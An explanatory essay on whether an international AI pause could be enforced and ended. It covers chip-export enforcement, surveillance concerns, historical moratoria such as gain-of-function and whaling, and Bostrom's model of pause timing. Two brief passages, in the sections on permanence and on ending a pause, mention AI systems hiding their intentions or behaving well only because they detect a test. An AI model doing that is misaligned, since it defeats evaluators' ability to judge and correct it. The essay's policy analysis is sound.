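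An AI treaty would need many more people. Remote monitoring through the chips themselves would take two to five years to develop, on an estimate that Scher and colleagues use, so inspectors would have to visit in the meantime. The US nuclear regulator keeps two inspectors at each commercial power plant. At that rate, 500 data centres would need 1,000 inspectors, more than five times the number of BIS agents. (The number of data centres is illustrative.)

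Smuggling seems to have been extensive. CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* cites an estimate by Epoch, an AI research organisation, that between 290,000 and 1.6 million advanced chips illegally reached China in 2024 and 2025. Even 290,000 chips would be enough for 29 clusters of 10,000. The estimate is very rough, since its upper figure is more than five times the lower one.

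BIS's own figures look much better. Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement* reports that penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and that officials checked 1,840 shipments or buyers in 73 countries during the fiscal year. They also added 142 names to the Entity List, which restricts sales to the companies on it. But former officials told CBS News that the additions then stopped.

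These accounts mostly cover different periods. The fiscal year ended in September 2025, and the last additions before the gap came on 9 October. A $95 million penalty against Cadence, a chip-design software company, accounts for most of the $108 million in administrative penalties, so the total is a poor measure of chip smuggling. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* reports that government training and outreach slowed as penalties rose. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) also finds that the department is engaging less with industry. That could make violations harder to find, since companies often know more than officials about suspicious customers.

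In November 2026, a scandal at Nvidia put chip exports in the news. The Commerce Department soon issued a rule to close a loophole. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the department's first policy response to the scandal. A week after issuing the rule, the department added Megaspeed to the Entity List, a Singapore company it said it had been investigating since 2024. This speed suggests that a shortage of staff wasn't the only obstacle to enforcement. Officials had legal powers they weren't using, and publicity gave them a reason to act.

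Export controls are an imperfect guide to how well a treaty could be enforced. China's government has no wish to help enforce an American ban, whereas under a treaty it would have agreed to look for hidden chips. That would make enforcement easier, but treaty inspectors would also have to check what people do with chips, while export officials only need to know where chips go.

### Surveillance and rival countries

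A ban strict enough to work might require more surveillance than a free society should accept. The enforcement measures Scher lists include lie detectors, sting operations and software that monitors researchers' work devices. He warns that governments could misuse such powers to repress opponents or suppress legitimate research, though he thinks whistleblower programmes carry little of that risk.

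Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous to freedom, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. They add that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict some publications. The first argument will persuade only readers who think superintelligence is coming fairly soon and that someone could control it. A better reply is that inspectors can watch buildings instead of people as long as training takes thousands of chips. But this reply gets weaker as training becomes more efficient, and it doesn't apply to the limits on research.

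Other critics expect international enforcement to fail. Scher and colleagues themselves estimated in 2025 that an American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the two countries without global enforcement might gain a couple of years. Scher and colleagues propose denying chips to countries outside the treaty, imposing sanctions and, if necessary, disrupting dangerous projects by other means. Denying chips is plausible because the supply chain is concentrated, but threats against a nuclear-armed country would be much less credible.

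Researchers usually approach this question through the history of nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from that history. Critics of the comparison point out that AI is digital, difficult to detect and useful throughout the economy. Hatz argues that the differences can be instructive too. Several of the reviewed works study failures. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, according to one account because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The later Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb.

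A treaty that gives the United States and China vetoes may avoid the first problem for them but create it for other countries. India or France might see little reason to give up frontier AI under rules that only Washington and Beijing can change. Scher and colleagues would let other powerful countries join the council, but every new veto would make it harder to update the threshold.

Inspection rights may also go unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member country, which has no right to refuse, but no member has ever done so. The threat alone may deter cheating, or governments may prefer to avoid a diplomatic row. With AI, hesitation could do more harm, because once someone has trained and copied a dangerous model, an inspection can't undo it.

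## Do temporary moratoria end, and would an AI pause?

A moratorium is a ban that its makers present as temporary. Some people who would reject a permanent ban on frontier AI might accept a moratorium if they trusted that it would end. Many supporters of a pause worry instead that it would end before the technology was safe.

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher (not the Barnett who wrote *The Closing Window*), argued in 2023 that moratoria on technology either end quickly or become indefinite bans. His examples of short moratoria were the 1974 pause in recombinant DNA research and the 2014 pause in American funding for gain-of-function research, which alters pathogens in ways that can make them more dangerous. Among those that became indefinite bans, he listed the 1958 pause in nuclear testing, which led to the 1963 test ban treaty, and the moratoria on human cloning and on heritable changes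 to human genes.

Two of these cases show that whether a moratorium counts as temporary depends partly on when it is judged. The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in 1961, and AI Impacts notes that the most powerful bomb in history exploded that year. The treaty followed in 1963 and still allowed underground tests. The gain-of-function moratorium ended in 2017 but returned in 2025.

### Two moratoria that ended

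In July 1974 a group of American biologists asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA until they understood the risks better. They had no legal power to enforce this, but researchers seem to have complied. The moratorium lasted about seven months, until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, where scientists agreed that most of the work could resume under safety precautions that matched the risk of each experiment.

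In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments, and later extended it. The council asked a panel of local residents, most of whom weren't scientists, to study the question. The panel recommended allowing the research with extra safeguards, and the council agreed in early 1977. This shows that public involvement doesn't always prolong a moratorium, although Cambridge isn't a typical city, since it is home to Harvard and MIT.

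The gain-of-function moratorium began on 17 October 2014, when the US government announced that it would stop funding some of this research. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, ended it after three years and two months, on 19 December 2017, with its *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017).

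The government had required a new review system before it would lift the moratorium, according to BioCentury's *Federal funding ban lifted for pathogen research* (2017). Under that system, independent experts would assess the safety, benefits and ethics of the riskiest proposals before the health department considered funding them. Collins, then the NIH director, credited advice from the National Academies and a national biosecurity board with guiding the policy. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reports that some scientists were relieved and planned to resume their experiments.

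Both moratoria ended because people who wanted the work to continue wrote rules for doing it more carefully, and the people with the power to lift the moratorium accepted those rules as enough, not because scientists had proved the research safe. Some critics disagreed. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* quotes a scientist who still doubted that the benefits exceeded the potential harm. It also reports that NIH had continued to fund some gain-of-function experiments during the moratorium, so the pause was never complete.

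### How the gain-of-function moratorium came back

The COVID-19 pandemic made this research much more controversial because many people suspected the virus had escaped from a laboratory. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists the notices NIH issued that May and June to carry out the order.

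A permanent policy followed on 20 July 2026. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or resistant to treatment. It forbids federal funding for work that seeks or achieves one of them, or has a substantial risk of achieving one, if the result could seriously harm society. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director calls this the first explicit prohibition of such research. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, the policy replaces the earlier review rules, including those that allowed the first moratorium to end.

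The American Society for Microbiology warned that the broad definitions would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks, as quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Scientists' views had helped end the moratorium in 2017, but by 2026 the government had largely stopped deferring to scientists.

The new prohibition covers only federally funded research. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all such work would require a new statute. A future president could therefore reverse the policy without Congress, just as officials ended the first moratorium and Trump began the second.

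The 2025 order also shows how a temporary suspension can grow longer without anyone voting to extend it. Trump suspended the research until officials had written a new policy. He asked for it within 120 days, but they took more than 14 months. The new policy continued the suspension for "potential" gain-of-function research, meaning work that might be permissible after review. That research has to wait until agencies have set up a review board and issued guidance, which is due within 180 days, by mid-January 2027. By then, some scientists will have waited about 20 months for permission to do experiments that the policy may not forbid.

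### Swiss crops and commercial whaling

In November 2005, 55.7% of Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops commercially. Parliament has since extended it five times, most recently until the end of 2030.

The Swiss government funded a national research programme on genetically modified crops during the moratorium's first years. In 2012 the researchers reported finding no risk to health or the environment specific to genetic modification. Parliament still extended the moratorium again soon afterwards, partly because few Swiss people had much to gain from the crops. Many consumers disliked them, and farmers could advertise their food as free of genetic modification.

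The moratorium on commercial whaling also outlasted its original purpose. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, which sets catch limits for its member countries, voted to reduce them to zero from 1986. It promised to assess the effects by 1990 and consider new limits. The commission's scientists developed a cautious method for calculating how many whales each population could safely lose. The commission accepted the method in 1994 but has never used it to allow commercial hunting.

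In 1982 many governments mainly wanted to let whale populations recover. Several now oppose killing whales at all, so evidence that a population has recovered doesn't change their votes. The moratorium is also hard to lift because doing so takes three quarters of the votes. Japan's 2018 proposal to allow limited commercial whaling needed 51 votes but got 27, with 41 against.

Countries that badly wanted to hunt whales found ways around the moratorium. Norway had formally objected to it and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Japan left the commission in 2019 and now hunts in its own waters. The moratorium persists partly because its strongest opponents don't have to obey it and so have less reason to keep fighting it.

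### Human cloning and heritable genome editing

Barnett's examples of cloning and genome editing fit his second group well. In 1997, the year scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep, California banned human reproductive cloning for five years. In 2002, with the moratorium about to expire, legislators made it permanent. Israel also began with a five-year ban and extended it more than once.

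It is harder to tell whether these laws prevent cloning. The US Congress has never made human cloning a crime, and several states have no law against it, but nobody has credibly claimed to have cloned a baby there or anywhere else. This suggests that a taboo is a large part of the reason. Other possible reasons are that cloning is dangerous (Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts) and that few people want a cloned child when they could have a child another way.

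Genome editing is a better test of the taboo because somebody broke it. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls when they were embryos, a change the twins could pass on to their children. Chinese guidelines forbade this, but no criminal law dealt with it specifically. Some foreign scientists knew of his plans, but none publicly raised the alarm. So the taboo didn't stop him or lead people to report him in time.

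The taboo shaped the response to He Jiankui. Scientists around the world condemned him within days, a court jailed him for three years for practising medicine illegally, and China made implanting edited embryos a specific crime in 2021. In a 2020 survey, the philosopher Françoise Baylis and colleagues found at least 70 countries that prohibited heritable genome editing and none that explicitly permitted it. The taboo and the laws probably reinforce each other, and no country has had one without the other for long enough for researchers to separate their effects.

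In the United States, the main legal barrier to heritable embryo editing is a budget provision that Congress first passed in December 2015. It prevents the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that involves a deliberate heritable change to an embryo. Congress must renew it every budget year and has done so repeatedly. In 2019 a House subcommittee left the provision out of its draft, but hardly anyone wanted to be responsible for letting it lapse, and the full committee put it back within weeks.

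Supporters of genome editing tried to reopen the question in 2025. Preventive, an American start-up, raised about $30 million to study whether editing embryos could safely prevent inherited diseases, with Sam Altman among its investors. Several cell and gene therapy organisations sought tighter restrictions, calling in May 2025 for a ten-year international moratorium. If companies begin to see a market in edited embryos, the existing restrictions will become much harder to renew in the yearly budget vote.

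### What separates the moratoria that end from those that last?

| Moratorium | Legal form | Who could lift it | Planned end | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Voluntary agreement | Scientists | When they understood the risks better | Ended in 1975 |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2014 | Federal funding policy | Executive branch | When it had new review rules | Ended in 2017, returned in 2025 |
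| Swiss genetically modified crops, 2005 | Constitutional provision, then statute | Voters, then parliament | After five years | Extended to the end of 2030 |
| Commercial whaling, 1982 | Treaty rule | Three quarters of the votes in the commission | Review by 1990 | Still in force |
| Human cloning in California, 1997 | State statute | Legislature | After five years | Permanent since 2002 |
| Heritable genome editing in the US, 2015 | Provision in the yearly budget | Congress | Every budget year | Renewed repeatedly |

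Moratoria with fixed end dates were no more likely to end than the others. All three continued, while the two moratoria that ended had no fixed date. Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium of 2011 also became a permanent phase-out.

Legal form better explains which moratoria ended. The two that ended were a voluntary agreement and a funding policy, which a small number of people could withdraw without a public vote. But the same flexibility let Trump bring back the restrictions on gain-of-function research, so informal moratoria may be easier both to end and to restart.

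Researchers wanted to resume work in both cases where the moratorium ended. Many Swiss plant scientists also wanted their moratorium lifted, but they failed. Biologists had far more influence over NIH than plant scientists had over the Swiss parliament. A research community's wishes seem to matter mainly when the officials in charge rely on its advice.

The moratorium on gain-of-function research ended in 2017 even though companies had little commercial interest in the work, so commercial demand wasn't necessary to end a moratorium. But the lack of demand probably helped the other moratoria last. Nobody was losing large sums because of the bans on cloning or on genetically modified crops in Switzerland, and the American bans on nuclear plants were safest from repeal when no company wanted to build one.

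Whether a moratorium ends may depend most on the kind of objection behind it. Scientists could answer a fear of accidents with better laboratories and more careful review, but such measures don't answer someone who thinks cloning a person or killing a whale is wrong however carefully it is done. Swiss opposition to genetically modified crops falls somewhere in between. This explanation fits the cases fairly well, but there are only six, all well known. Many obscure moratoria may have expired without anyone writing about them.

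### Would an AI pause become permanent?

In 2023 Barnett put the chance of lasting legal restrictions on advanced AI between 10% and 50%. He meant restrictions with no predictable end that would delay the technology's spread by more than ten years. He thought they could arise through an explicit ban, a temporary pause that governments kept extending, or rules so strict that they amounted to a ban.

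Barnett expected governments to extend a pause by default, because nobody knows how to prove that an advanced AI system is safe. The main fear is that a system might hide its intentions, so good behaviour in tests wouldn't be enough proof. A long pause might also make ending it look more dangerous, because chips and training methods could keep improving in the meantime and AI might then advance suddenly when training resumed. Researchers call this unused potential an overhang.

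He also thought that governments could maintain such a pause for more than a few decades only with a worldwide police state. Training would eventually become so cheap that governments would have to monitor ordinary computers, and any country that left the agreement could become enormously rich. He compared the problem to tax havens, which have survived many attempts at international cooperation because each haven gains from staying out. He acknowledged that he could be wrong about this.

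A pause that required a police state would be less likely to last, though, because people might abandon it rather than accept constant surveillance. The blogger Scott Alexander makes this point in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*. If an AI treaty failed, he expects it would be because countries didn't sign or obey it, as with other failed treaties. He thinks people who dislike AI might support a ban, but not once it interfered with their laptops. Replying to similar criticism, Barnett said his argument still counts against seeking an indefinite pause, because such a pause would be either impossible or oppressive.

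Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts argues that long pauses are possible without a police state because they have happened before. He points to nuclear power in the United States, geoengineering and medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Regulation or opposition nearly stopped each one while the rest of society carried on. He thinks regulating an industry heavily in its main centre of innovation often stops progress instead of moving it abroad, because few places have the skills, money and institutions new technology needs. He also expects AI training methods to improve much more slowly during a pause, because investors and researchers would move to other fields.

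Heninger and Barnett disagree more about whether an AI pause could last centuries than about whether it could last decades. Most of Heninger's historical evidence concerns pauses of about 50 years, and Barnett accepted that ordinary regulation might stop AI research for that long. Heninger doubts that a police state would help sustain a pause for centuries, because each generation has to persuade the next to maintain its institutions.

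Heninger's examples show that ordinary institutions can restrain a technology for decades, but not how likely they are to restrain AI. Unlike AI, geoengineering had few companies ready to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on it. In his Verfassungsblog essay, Matthijs Maas lists public aversion and control by a single institution among the things that helped restrain past technologies, and he thinks both are weaker for AI. When a reader compared AI to human cloning, Barnett replied that AI uses the same chips as video games, and that few people find a chatbot disgusting.

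The six moratoria above also suggest that a national AI pause would probably end, or lose its force, within years. Demand for AI is enormous, foreign rivals would continue developing it, and training thresholds become outdated quickly. But as with the technologies whose moratoria have lasted, nobody has a safety precaution for AI that would satisfy most critics. The AI researcher Nora Belrose adds, in a passage that Astral Codex Ten reprints, that lifting a pause could become a political fight almost unrelated to the state of safety research. This has already happened to some extent with gain-of-function research in the United States.

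### Who imposes the pause

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has written about superintelligence for decades, thinks the risk of permanence depends on who imposes the pause. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, lists more than a dozen ways a pause could go wrong. One is that a short moratorium "calcifies into a de facto permaban". He compares three kinds:

- **A leading company pauses alone.** It can afford to wait only until a rival catches up, so the pause ends by itself. At present that would be after a few months.
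- **A government imposes a moratorium.** This can last longer than it should. Bostrom considers permanence more likely if the moratorium comes from a political movement that stigmatises superintelligence than if officials adopt it for practical reasons.
- **Countries agree on a worldwide prohibition.** This is the most likely to become permanent, because no country would be left where development could continue and show what the others were missing.

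Bostrom's point about stigma creates a dilemma for supporters of a pause, because a norm strong enough to make a pause work could also make it hard to end. Stigma could lead people to report illegal AI projects, as Geoffrey Miller hoped. But people who have come to see a technology as evil won't easily accept that it has become safe enough to use.

Bostrom also describes how a pause could continue even though everyone intends to end it. A person who has decided to swim may stand at the edge of cold water and keep waiting another minute. Decision-makers could postpone the launch of superintelligence in the same way, because the danger is immediate and most of the benefits come later. Even people with consistent preferences could delay indefinitely if those in charge were always fairly young and healthy. They would have time to wait a few decades, and their successors would then be in the same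 position. Bostrom expects competition to prevent endless delay unless one company, country or international body controls the decision.

### What would an overlong pause cost?

Bostrom's paper includes a model of how long to wait before launching superintelligence. The model counts only the remaining life expectancy of people alive today. It assumes they live another 40 years on average without superintelligence, and another 1,400 if a launch succeeds, because medicine improves so much. If the launch fails, everyone dies. Waiting gives researchers time to reduce the risk, but people die of ordinary causes in the meantime.

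If the launch comes after *t* years, a share *S* = *e*^(−*t*/40) of today's people are still alive, and the average number of remaining years is

40 × (1 − *S*) + 1,400 × *S* × (1 − risk at launch).

Suppose the risk of failure starts at 20% and halves every year. Launching at once gives 1,400 × 80% = 1,120 years. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* puts the best delay at 2.6 years, for which the formula gives about 1,271 years. The table also includes a starting risk of 80% and a 50-year pause.

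| Initial risk | Launch at once | Best delay | 50-year delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 1,120 years | 1,271 years (after 2.6 years) | 430 years |
| 80% | 280 years | 1,211 years (after 4.6 years) | 430 years |

With an initial risk of 20%, a short pause is better than none, but a pause of more than about nine years is worse. If a planned pause of 2.6 years has more than about an 18% chance of lasting 50 years instead, launching immediately gives a better result on average. Barnett's range of 10% to 50% includes 18%, although he was estimating something slightly different.

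If the initial risk is 80%, the conclusion reverses. Even a 50-year pause is better than launching at once, so a supporter of the pause has much less reason to worry about it becoming permanent. Much of the argument over indefinite pauses is about how dangerous the technology is.

These figures shouldn't guide policy directly. They depend on the assumptions that superintelligence would extend life enormously and that safety research would keep halving the risk. Bostrom also deliberately left out future generations, who would lose everything if humanity died out but relatively little from a delay. Including them would favour much longer pauses.

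### How should a pause end?

Lawmakers could end a pause on a fixed date, require regular votes to renew it, or make its end depend on a condition.

The simplest way to end a pause is to set a fixed date. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies to pause their largest experiments for six months. According to Astral Codex Ten, none of the participants in a later debate on AI pauses wanted to defend a six-month pause, although many had signed the letter. Companies might need six months to prepare their next large model anyway, and could then train it as soon as the pause ended. The pause would also end on that date even if researchers had made no progress on safety.

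Renewal votes let legislators consider new evidence, but the Swiss parliament extended its moratorium even when the evidence was reassuring. For AI, the more serious risk is probably that legislators would let a pause lapse because of an unrelated budget dispute or a brief loss of interest. A lapse would be much harder to reverse for AI than for crops.

Attaching a condition to a pause lets it end when its purpose has been met. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and strong public support for doing so. More than 100,000 people signed the statement. An international summit on genome editing had proposed similar conditions in 2015.

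These conditions are sensible in principle but hard to apply. Somebody has to decide which scientists count, how many must agree and how to measure public support. If consensus requires 90% of experts to agree, 11% can keep the pause going. The requirement for public support could also prolong a pause because people disliked AI for reasons unrelated to safety, such as losing their jobs. Bostrom accepts that allowing development once it meets safety standards could in theory be better than an outright ban, but he doubts that lawmakers could define the standards precisely enough.

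Whether a moratorium ends also depends on who can meet the condition for ending it. US officials ended the first gain-of-function moratorium by writing review rules, which they could do themselves. But ending California's nuclear moratorium depends on a federal waste site that the state can't build. The Sanders bill requires a new department with staff and rules, a condition that politicians would control.

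| How the pause ends | If AI is still dangerous | If AI has become safe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed date | The pause ends anyway | It continues until the date |
| Renewal votes | Legislators may let it lapse | They may renew it out of habit |
| A condition that officials can meet themselves | They may declare it met too soon | They may delay |
| Scientific consensus and public support | Companies and politicians may press for a weaker test | Nobody may be able to show that the condition is met |

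Lawmakers could combine these methods by keeping the pause in force by default, naming a body to judge the evidence and requiring it to publish a decision every two years. This would prevent an accidental lapse and make it harder to leave the pause in place through inattention, but judging the evidence would be no easier.

They could also end the pause gradually, as the biologists at Asilomar did, by allowing lower-risk work first and requiring stricter precautions for the rest. Astral Codex Ten describes a "regulatory pause" of this kind, which would last only until governments set up an agency to examine new models. Barnett preferred licences and compulsory liability insurance to a pause, so people on both sides of the argument might accept such a system. But an agency can approve so little that the pause continues in practice, as many critics think happened with American nuclear power.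 The agency can also approve a dangerous model that behaved well only because it detected the test.
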